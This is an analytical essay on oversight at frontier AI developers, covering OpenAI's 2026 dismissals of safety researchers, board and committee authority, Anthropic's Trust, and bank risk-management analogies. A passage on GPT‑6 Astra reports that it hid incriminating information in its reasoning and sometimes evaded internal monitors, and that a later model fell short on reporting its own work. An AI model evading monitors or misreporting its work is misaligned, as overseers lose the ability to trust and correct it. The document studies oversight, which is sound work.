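The engineers and testers who work with a control every day are often the most likely to notice that it has failed. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected breach, or a problem with how the company applies the framework, through a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to correct the problems it confirms. The framework leaves other details to that policy, including any protection from retaliation, and doesn't specify who would investigate a complaint about the chief executive. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can at least take concerns to an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy.

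Employees also need enough information to object. A tester who can see the SAG's recommendation can tell whether the company followed it, but the limits on access to highly sensitive material may apply most to the most dangerous models. The September guidelines would let staff request original transcripts and samples of a misaligned model's output while the company investigates a serious incident, which would help them check the official explanation.

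Access to directors matters most when the complaint is about senior management. An investigation examined Sam Altman's conduct before he rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024. Employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The investigators may have heard less from the staff with the most to lose. Employees could also lose money by speaking out after they left, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that year, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

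### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On October 8 they published a letter disputing the decision, addressed to the company's directors, the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

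Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and he believes these warnings were the real reason for his dismissal. OpenAI relies on that ability because some of its monitors use a model's reasoning to determine whether to raise an alert.

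Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believes the three lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

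The researchers also denied giving The Information the material for an article about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They also wrote that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email.

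OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, and said the company does not dismiss people for raising them. They gave no further details because, they said, OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

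The public evidence consists mostly of statements from the two sides. OpenAI's replies did not include the investigation's findings or the messages the company objected to. Privacy is an ordinary reason for an employer to withhold them, so I wouldn't count the omission heavily against OpenAI. The researchers' claim about directors should be among the easier ones to check, since the directors know whether it is true.

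Both accounts could also be partly right. The three may have shared something they should not have, and managers may have punished them more harshly because they were troublesome. To find out, one would have to compare their treatment with that of other employees who made similar mistakes. It is fair to ask for this comparison because OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

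Wang wrote that they were not the first whom OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 the company reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time there, over alleged leaks. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Two episodes are weak evidence of retaliation, even if they look like a pattern. Safety researchers often work with outsiders, so a strict rule about sharing information will catch more of them even if managers apply it evenly.

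The dismissals discourage internal dissent whichever side is right. Remaining employees don't know what the three did, so they can't tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves, and the cautious choice is to say less to outsiders and perhaps to their own managers. OpenAI could reduce this fear without publishing a personnel file. The SSC could examine the evidence and state whether it supported dismissal, and the company could give staff a written list of what they may share with each outside evaluator.

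The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to scale back its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro reports. The evaluators will talk with the researchers and engineers who do the work, so more employees will soon be in the position Korbak was in.

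## How far chief executives and boards stand from operations

The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their letter partly to the company's directors, who can overrule its managers. But directors see much less of the daily work than an engineer on duty during a training run does. Business historians and economists have debated since the 1960s whether this distance makes senior people better judges.

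### Strategic and operating decisions

In *Strategy and Structure* (1962), the historian Alfred Chandler studied how large American companies such as Du Pont and General Motors reorganised as they grew. They created divisions, each responsible for one product line and its profits, and put a general office above them. Division managers made operating decisions, such as how to run a factory with the money they had. The general office made strategic decisions, such as which divisions should get more money. Economists call this structure the multidivisional form, or M-form.

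Chandler thought distance from operations helped top executives because it gave them time to plan, and because someone who didn't run a division was less likely to favour one. But he didn't expect them to rely on the divisions' own reports. The general office had financial and technical staffs who audited the divisions, which made it, in Chandler's words, "less the captive of its operating organizations" (quoted in Freeland, *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation*).

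The economist Oliver Williamson turned this history into a theory. He assumed that division managers would pursue their own goals when they could, and that headquarters could not follow everything they did. In *Microanalytic Business History*, he compares headquarters to a miniature capital market that monitors the divisions and moves cash to those with the best prospects. A holding company also owns several businesses, but he considered it little more than a shell because it lacks the staff to check on them.

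In *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), Williamson called an M-form "corrupted" when its general management became heavily involved in operations. Such a company still has divisions and auditors, but its top executives are too close to the work to judge it well. Suppose the chief executive of Harrier's developer spends the spring choosing training tasks and promises customers a June launch. If the testers report a serious fault in May, he has to judge a plan that is largely his own.

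### What General Motors did

GM was one of the main examples behind this theory, but Freeland found from its internal memos that the company had followed it only briefly. Soon after creating the M-form in the 1920s, GM's executives began to mix planning with operations. Alfred Sloan, who led GM for more than 30 years, wanted division managers to help make company policy. In 1945 all five car divisions had seats on the committee that approved policy, authorised spending and reviewed the divisions' performance, so the managers were helping to review themselves.

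Williamson worried about top executives moving down into operations, whereas Sloan brought operating managers up into strategy. The chemical company Du Pont, which owned about 25% of GM's voting shares, opposed Sloan for decades and wanted strategy kept strictly separate from operations. GM adopted that separation in 1958, after the most profitable decade in its history, and then began a long decline. The Chevrolet division's return on investment reportedly fell from 55.4% in 1964 to 10.3% in 1969.

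Freeland argues that a company can't run on orders alone. Headquarters rarely knows enough to tell whether managers are really trying, so it needs their consent, and people are more willing to carry out a plan they helped make. The 1958 structure excluded managers from planning and led to internal conflict.

GM had been losing sales of small cars to Volkswagen since the mid-1950s, and the 1973 oil embargo would have hurt it under any structure. But Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, partly support Freeland. Their possible causes of the decline include GM's belief that levels of the hierarchy needed little shared knowledge and could make decisions by financial criteria. One company's history can't settle the matter, but GM's record is good evidence that a company can prosper without strict separation, and weaker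 evidence that separation caused GM's decline.

Freeland also mostly measured profit, and a structure that helps a company sell cars may be bad at stopping an unsafe one. His account of executives who left management but stayed on the board is more useful for safety review. Sloan and others in this position began to agree with the outside owners, and even rejected positions they had held as managers. They still knew the business well, so their new role had probably changed their judgement. This suggests that distance can protect a director from the pressure to defend a plan, though it doesn't show whether Sloan was right before or after he changed his mind.

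### Whether an AI chief executive is an operator

Most chief executives of frontier developers do some general management and some operating work. Allocating computing power is general management in Chandler's sense, because it divides the company's scarcest resource among competing uses. Setting Harrier's launch date is an operating decision. Approving residual risk is general management when the chief executive decides how much risk the company will accept from any model, and an operating decision when the chief executive decides that Harrier's filters are good enough to meet that limit.

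Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designated deputy accepts each model's residual risk and provides the resources for safety work. Williamson would probably have called this a corrupted M-form, though he might not have counted a company like OpenAI as an M-form.

A company that earns most of its money from one family of models has no independent divisions to compare. Its next launch may determine most of next year's revenue, so the launch date is a strategic decision as well as an operating one. A chief executive who left it to others would be giving up one of the most important decisions in the company. He could more realistically set the acceptable risk in advance and let a deputy who did not choose the launch date judge whether Harrier stays within it. OpenAI's framework allows for this, although the deputy's career would presumably still depend on the chief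 executive.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, looks more like the companies Chandler studied. If DeepMind delays Harrier by a month, Alphabet still earns money from search, advertising and cloud services, so its chief executive can more easily listen to bad news. Microsoft could likewise keep selling its office software with an older model. But the divisions Chandler studied mostly served separate markets, whereas Google puts Gemini into many of its products, so one delay could disappoint several division heads, all of whom can complain to the same chief executive.

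A larger company's board also has less time for each decision. Suppose the boards of a single-product laboratory and a conglomerate with ten equal businesses each have 60 hours a quarter. The laboratory's directors could spend all 60 on its models, while the conglomerate's could spend six on theirs. The conglomerate's directors would have less at stake in Harrier's launch, but they would also be less able to tell whether the tests had covered its most dangerous uses.

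### What a board controls when it lacks information

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she doesn't know enough to choose for herself, she does better on average by accepting his proposal. One of their examples is a board and its management.

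The board learns enough to choose for itself with probability E, and management learns enough with probability e. B is the value to the board of its preferred option, and α is the share of that value it gets on average from management's preferred option. The board can expect

value = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of the time the directors spend learning.

Suppose a board has the final say on 100 decisions about releases. Each decision scores one point if the company does what a well-informed board would choose, and zero otherwise. Management knows enough to propose an option 90% of the time, and it prefers the option a well-informed board would choose 80% of the time. The board understands only 20% of the decisions well enough to choose for itself.

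In those 20 cases, the board gets what it wants. In the other 80, management makes 72 proposals, and the board accepts all of them. About 58 match what the board would have chosen, and it would have rejected the other 14 or so if it had known more. In the remaining eight cases, nobody knows enough, so nothing happens. The board scores about 78 points, before counting the directors' time.

This board has formal authority over all 100 decisions but real authority over 20. It overrules management fewer than four times, but it would have objected to 14 more proposals if it had understood them. Outsiders who count only the overrulings might therefore overestimate how often the board and management agree.

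If the directors worked harder and understood 60 decisions, they would score about 89 points and accept about seven proposals they would have rejected had they understood them. But managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to investigate. If managers were informed about 50% of decisions instead of 90%, the board would score 76 points, slightly fewer than before the directors worked harder.

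This cost varies with the kind of safety work. Aghion and Tirole note that when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer monitoring simply makes people behave better. Skipping a required test of Harrier is wrong in this sense, so directors don't discourage anyone's initiative by checking that the company ran the tests. They should be more careful about redesigning the safeguards, because staff may then stop looking for better ones.

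Another assumption of the model is that an uninformed board gains on average by saying yes. This may be false when there is a small chance of disaster. Suppose Harrier's launch would bring $1 billion in benefits but has a 1-in-200 chance of causing $300 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1.5 billion, so a board that knows nothing else should refuse.

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case, in which one of the options would hurt the superior but she can't tell which. She can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules the harmful option out. A board could do this without understanding everything about Harrier, but only if it could verify the evidence. It could probably verify a log showing that a test took place more easily than a claim that Harrier will behave well in untested situations.

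Urgency also shifts real authority to management. A superior who has less time before a product becomes obsolete investigates less and is more likely to accept what management proposes. Frontier models can lose their lead within months, so this is a serious problem for the boards of the companies that develop them. Aghion and Tirole add that directors who get involved only once the documents are final usually have to approve them.

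Managers may also choose not to share what they know. In the model, a manager who has to obey the board compares its preferred option with his own. He benefits from informing the board only if its option would give him a share of his own option's benefit larger than e, his chance of having a proposal ready. In the example e is 0.9, so he keeps quiet unless that share is more than 90%. A board that can overrule managers can therefore end up with less of the information it needs to do so. The SSC could counter this by hearing from the testers directly.

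### The attempt to remove Altman

On November 17, 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

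OpenAI's directors may have known very little about the company's operations. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) discusses former director Helen Toner's account that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. If so, the board could not use its formal authority over a major launch, because nobody told it there was a decision to make. Toner was one of the directors who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, so she had a reason to describe management unfavourably. Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, said a review had found that the dismissal was not about product safety.

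Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to dismiss its chief executive. The dismissal failed because the company could not operate without its staff, much as Freeland would have expected. Many employees hoped to sell shares at a high price, so their letter was not simply a vote of confidence in Altman, but a board can't easily ignore its staff, whatever their motives.

The episode is better evidence about dismissing a chief executive than about delaying a model. Delaying Harrier by a month would annoy employees, but few would resign over it. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where a subordinate acts without prior approval and his superior can stop him only by causing serious harm, so she intervenes only when the likely loss from letting him continue is larger. In 2023 the directors nearly lost the company by intervening. A board with no less harmful way to intervene would have to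 tolerate many bad launches before dismissing the chief executive was worthwhile.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created a safety committee in May 2024, but at first it had little distance from management. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior staff, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and safety systems. Six of the nine members therefore helped to run the company they were reviewing, much like the division managers on Sloan's committee at GM. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

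In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined the board in June. Chief executive Sam Altman and the senior staff were no longer members. The committee gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

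The change made the committee more independent but left it with less first-hand knowledge. The heads of preparedness and safety systems had known which tests gave odd results, and their successors now had to tell the committee. Company leaders brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it hears regularly from representatives of the safety and security teams. These briefings help, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention auditors who work for the committee, like those in Chandler's general office. The business has since become OpenAI Group, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls, and the SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board. Without its own auditors, the Foundation risks becoming more like Williamson's holding company than a general office like Chandler's.

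OpenAI published little about the SSC's part in the 2026 release of GPT‑6 Astra, which would have been a good test of these powers. OpenAI reached a conclusion about the model's hacking ability and published a warning the next day, August 7. By September 1, it had judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain, who manage the company's safety work, explained the safeguards to reporters, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

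OpenAI didn't mention the SSC in its August 7 post, its September 1 post or its release-day summary. Companies rarely publish their directors' deliberations, so the committee may have met several times in those four weeks without saying so publicly. But outsiders can't tell whether it approved the release, asked for changes or only received a briefing. OpenAI could clarify this without disclosing technical secrets by publishing the date of the SSC's review and whether the committee objected.

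Astra's results also show why a director needs technical knowledge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could come from misbehaviour the monitors missed, because OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI's other tests do suggest that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol, so the improvement may well be real. But a director without technical knowledge could easily conclude that Astra misbehaved half as often, and not know to ask how much of the drop came from better behaviour.

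Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, is well placed to ask. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, where he must stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. His appointment makes the board better informed, but one part-time director has a limited effect. If he doubled the number of decisions the board understood in the earlier example from 20 to 40, the board would still wrongly accept about 11 proposals, down from about 14.

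Management also sometimes stops a release without visible pressure from the board. That seems to have happened with GPT‑6.1 Astra, which Jain said also fell short on telling users what work it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A board that seems inactive could still have some effect in such cases, because directors may have influenced the decision privately or managers may have expected an objection and acted first.

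### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is further from operations. In September 2023 the company described it as five people with no financial interest in Anthropic, who would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees are neither managers nor directors and, unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, gain nothing from an early launch.

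But the trustees normally depend on others for information about operations. Suppose Anthropic's directors learn of half of the serious internal disagreements over models, and the trustees learn of 40% of those. The trustees would then know of one disagreement in five.

The trustees' main power, replacing directors, is also slow and potentially disruptive. If Anthropic were about to release Harrier with weak safeguards, new directors could overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but the launch might be over by then, and a dismissal could provoke the same reaction from staff as at OpenAI. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. That protects the company from trustees who behave badly, but it might make good trustees reluctant to oppose investors.

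The powers Anthropic added in 2026 are easier to use. The Trust must approve some Risk Reports, which gives the trustees a say before the company acts. They can also request an outside review without removing anyone from a job, and the review would give them information that hadn't first passed through management and the board.

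## How financial firms separate risk review from business

Bank directors, like Anthropic's trustees, need to hear about risks from someone other than the managers who profit from taking them. A loan or a trade often earns money at once and goes wrong years later, after the person who arranged it has collected a bonus and moved on. Banks have responded by separating risk review from business in several ways, sometimes because regulators required it.

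### Selling a loan and approving it

In the simplest arrangement, the person who sells a loan cannot approve it. A loan officer finds the borrower and argues for the loan. A credit officer in the risk department, who gains nothing when the loan goes through, can approve it, refuse it or ask for more collateral. The bank enforces this through its own lending limits, and government examiners later check a sample of the files.

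This arrangement also has some of the best supporting evidence. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Risk managers had to approve any application that scored on the risky side of a cut-off, while loan officers decided the others alone. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off were nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their default rates was probably due to the risk managers. Berg found that their involvement cut defaults by more than half. The bank also moved the cut-off during the study, which gave him a second check on the result.

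The finding supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give competing tasks to different people. But the risk managers in Berg's study could refuse a loan, so the study measures the combined effect of separation and a veto. It can't show what effect they would have had with only the power to advise.

A bank can also get franker reports without a separate review department. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers to new borrowers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports contained more bad news and were more accurate. Officers' careers suffered less when they reported a bad loan themselves than when their successors found it.

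### Research apart from investment banking

In the late 1990s, Wall Street analysts published advice on the shares of companies that their investment banking colleagues wanted as clients. The bankers often influenced the analysts' pay, and some analysts recommended shares they ridiculed in private emails. In April 2003, ten firms settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission, New York's attorney general and other regulators for about $1.4 billion.

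The settlement gave research its own reporting line, offices and budget. Bankers lost their say in which companies analysts covered and how much analysts earned, and legal or compliance staff had to sit in on many conversations between the two groups. Courts could enforce the terms against the ten firms, and industry rules applied similar restrictions more widely. Few companies have separated two groups so thoroughly, but the settlement protected only what analysts wrote and gave them no power to stop a banking deal.

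*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts' recommendations before and after the new rules. Afterwards, analysts whose firms did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to be optimistic about its stock, but they were still reluctant to be pessimistic. Recommendations overall also became less informative, possibly because the rules cut analysts off from what bankers knew or ended the banking profits that had paid for research. Markets were also recovering from a crash at the time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of separation.

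### Effective challenge of models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how much a portfolio could lose in a day. A trader whose limit depends on that estimate would like it to be low. Validation, which means checking whether a model works as intended and where it fails, therefore needs people who don't benefit from a particular answer.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need an incentive to challenge models, the competence to follow the mathematics, and enough influence that developers can't ignore them. A validator who would lose her bonus by rejecting a model lacks the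 incentive.

Under the 2011 guidance, validators were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings to more senior people. If they found significant faults, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. But the regulators didn't require a separate department. They wrote that separate reporting lines could support independence, but that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", such as how often a bank had changed a model because of validation. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. The regulators were more wary of relying on a model's users, who are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them.

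On April 17, 2026, American regulators replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of effective challenge, including that reviewers need independence and enough standing to get changes made. However, it puts less weight on organisational structure and ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review. This is reasonable up to a point, since a separate team can do poor work, but a bank could use it to justify leaving validators under the people whose models they check.

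The revised guidance also gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before validating it, as long as the bank considers the model's limitations and puts suitable controls on its use. The 2011 version mentioned a shortage of data. A manager under time pressure can nearly always claim an urgent business need, whereas a shortage of data is a fact about the model.

Enforcement is also weak, because supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

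The regulators also excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they considered too new and fast-changing. A bank that used Harrier to assess borrowers would have to work out suitable controls under its general risk policies. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. Effective challenge may still be a good idea for frontier models, but it isn't yet an established banking practice for them.

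### A chief risk officer with access to the board

A chief risk officer (CRO) looks at the bank's risks as a whole, including those that seem small in each division but add up, while a credit officer reviews individual loans and a validator reviews individual models. The CRO usually proposes limits, checks that divisions stay within them, and can take a dispute to the chief executive or the directors. Rules that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014 required large American banks to have a CRO who reported to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. That makes it harder for the chief executive to keep a warning from the directors, though the chief executive may still have a lot of influence over the CRO's career.

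The best-known study of whether this helps is Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They collected information by hand on 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and gave each one a score for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six measures:

- whether the company had a CRO or an equivalent;
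- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across companies. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

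The job title of chief risk officer (CRO) can't by itself explain these differences. Only 40% of the companies had a CRO in 1994, but all did by 2008, when many banks were in trouble. Across all the years, CROs were among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time.

The link may still not be causal. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its CRO well, in which case its lower risk comes from its caution rather than from the CRO. The paper reports some evidence of this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

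To deal with this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences in caution between banks. But a bank's attitude can change: after a bad year, new managers might sell risky assets and promote the CRO at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole link, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate. The result also depends partly on adjusting correctly for other differences, especially size, because large banks tend to have both riskier businesses and stronger risk functions. Without those adjustments, the correlation between a bank's score and its tail risk the next year was negative but not statistically significant.

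Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested the reporting line more directly in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. Banks whose CRO reported to the board lost less in the crisis than those whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. This is also a correlation, and a board that wants to hear from its CRO may be more careful in other ways.

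*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) tracked 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those that appointed a CRO went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that regulators hoped CROs would limit. The authors suggest that many CROs saw their job as earning the best return for a given risk, and that other managers became less careful once somebody else was responsible for risk. The study suggests that a company can become less safe after appointing a head of risk. This doesn't contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who mostly measured how powerful the CRO was.

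### How the three lines fit together

The three lines model assigns each of these people to a line. Loan officers, traders and their managers are the first line, which owns the risks. The CRO's staff and the compliance department are the second, which both helps and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third, and usually reports to the board through its audit committee.

If a trader exceeds a limit, the trader's manager and a risk officer in the second line should both notice. The internal auditor checks whether such breaches generally reach the right people and whether anyone acts on them, but doesn't approve trades or set limits. Under the Federal Reserve's revised guidance, internal auditors have a similar role with models and generally assess the validation process instead of repeating the validation. Regulators expect banks to have an internal audit function, and the New York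 Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have one.

The origins of the three lines of defense model are unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces its first explicit mention to around 2003 and its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

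The revision dropped "of defense" from the name and gave more attention to the board and to helping a company achieve its goals. It places the first two lines within management and lets a company combine or separate them. Only internal audit has to be independent of management. A developer could therefore put all its safety testers in the research division and still claim to follow the three lines model, as long as it had independent auditors. Keeping testers separate from research would take an additional requirement.

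Most large companies say they use the model. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, although the survey left out people who had not heard of it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their company had adopted it, including 96% of those at financial firms.

The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Most of the evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger drop in risk. However, the sample was small, and managers who have just been through an audit may overestimate how safe their units are.

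Critics argue that second-line staff are often too close to the people who make the profits, or know too little to challenge them. Second-line staff may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Having several lines can make everyone less careful, because people in each line assume that another will catch mistakes. Some critics have proposed a fourth line, made up of supervisors and external auditors, but adding lines would not necessarily make anyone more careful.

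### Wells Fargo: risk staff who answered to the business

Wells Fargo employees opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for, because the bank's retail division had set sales targets that many of them could not meet honestly. The bank's independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017.

Wells Fargo had a company-wide chief risk officer (CRO) and an internal audit department, but it let its divisions largely run themselves. The retail division's senior risk officer reported mainly to the head of the division, whose reputation depended on sales. The CRO had limited authority over the division's risk staff. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct between 2011 and 2016. In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee of only 230 dismissals, and directors learned the full number when the bank settled with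 regulators in September 2016.

This is good evidence against having risk staff answer to the head of a business. A separate reporting line would have given the risk officer less reason to accept the division's explanation that a few dishonest employees were to blame. But it might not have been enough. Internal auditors, who were outside the division, tested the controls for catching misconduct and generally found them effective, but they didn't look for the cause of the misconduct. Staff in the central legal and personnel departments also tended to treat the cases as separate incidents.

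The directors who commissioned the report had some reason to blame managers for the board's ignorance, but they also criticised themselves for not centralising the risk function earlier.

### Credit Suisse: a separate function that did not act

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a client, the investment firm Archegos, could not pay what it owed. Archegos had used contracts called swaps to make very large bets on the shares of a few companies. The bank held far too little collateral, called margin, to cover its losses if the bets failed. Its board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and published the findings that July.

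Credit Suisse had a credit risk department separate from the business and a risk team inside it. Both knew that the bank's estimate of what it could lose on its client Archegos had risen during 2020 to more than ten times the $20 million limit. Risk staff asked for more margin but did not insist on a deadline, and the business told them it was working on the matter. Between March 11 and March 19, 2021, while Archegos was putting off a discussion of higher margin, the bank returned $2.4 billion to it with the approval of staff in both risk teams. Archegos collapsed about a week later.

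The bank had earned only about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, so the loss equaled more than 300 years of that revenue. The investigators found no fraud. They blamed a lax attitude to risk, inexperienced staff, and an unwillingness to have difficult conversations or raise problems with senior people.

The credit risk department was formally separate from the business and had the information it needed. Separation protected its judgement, but didn't make anyone willing to act on it against a valued client. A rule requiring the bank to stop trading with any client that stayed above its limit for more than a few days would probably have helped more than another reporting line, because enforcing the limit wouldn't have depended on someone having the courage to argue for it.

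### Silicon Valley Bank: a vacant post

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, found that the bank had gone without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. A new one took over a couple of months before the failure.

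The vacancy probably wasn't the main cause. The bank had bought many of the bonds while it still had a CRO, and its executives' bonuses did not depend on how well they managed risk. The review also seriously faulted the bank's supervisors, who saw many of the problems but were slow to force changes. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate their failings.

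In April 2022, the month the CRO stepped down, the bank changed a model that had shown it was over its limit for interest rate risk. The bank adopted a new assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the measured risk even though it held the same bonds. The reviewers considered the change poorly supported. Effective challenge is meant to stop this kind of decision, and a strong CRO would have been well placed to object.

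A rule requiring a chief risk officer didn't help while nobody held the job, and OpenAI's framework could have the same weakness if its Head of Preparedness post stays empty. A board can guard against this by naming a deputy in advance and limiting which risks the company may take until someone fills the post.

### Schuett's proposals for AI developers

Schuett's 2022 paper applies the three lines to companies such as OpenAI and Google. At Harrier's developer, the first line would include the research lead who builds the model and the managers above him, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. The research lead would be responsible for building the model and for finding and reducing its risks. Schuett advises against dividing the final responsibility between several executives, because each might leave it to the others.

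The second line would consist of a risk management team and the legal and compliance staff. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the whole process and could report to the board's risk committee. A large technology company could extend its existing risk team, which probably focuses mainly on lawsuits and reputation, to cover harm to society. A smaller laboratory would have to create a team or assign the work to existing staff.

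Schuett doubts that technical safety, ethics or policy teams should have this role, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. But the technical safety team may be the only people outside Harrier's development who can tell whether its tests are any good. A second line made up of lawyers and general risk managers could easily have the weakness that critics see in banks, where second-line staff sometimes know too little to challenge the business. Developers would probably need to move some technical testers into the second line and make their new responsibility clear.

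Schuett's later paper, cited above on separation, deals with the third line, internal audit. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust what the CRO tells it about the size of the risks. At Harrier, auditors could ask why the company had tested for some dangerous abilities and not others. They could sit in on the meetings where researchers interpret the results, and object if the researchers settled too quickly on a convenient interpretation. They could also hire outside hackers to test the company's security, and use interviews and documents to find out whether staff had followed the safety framework in practice or only on paper.

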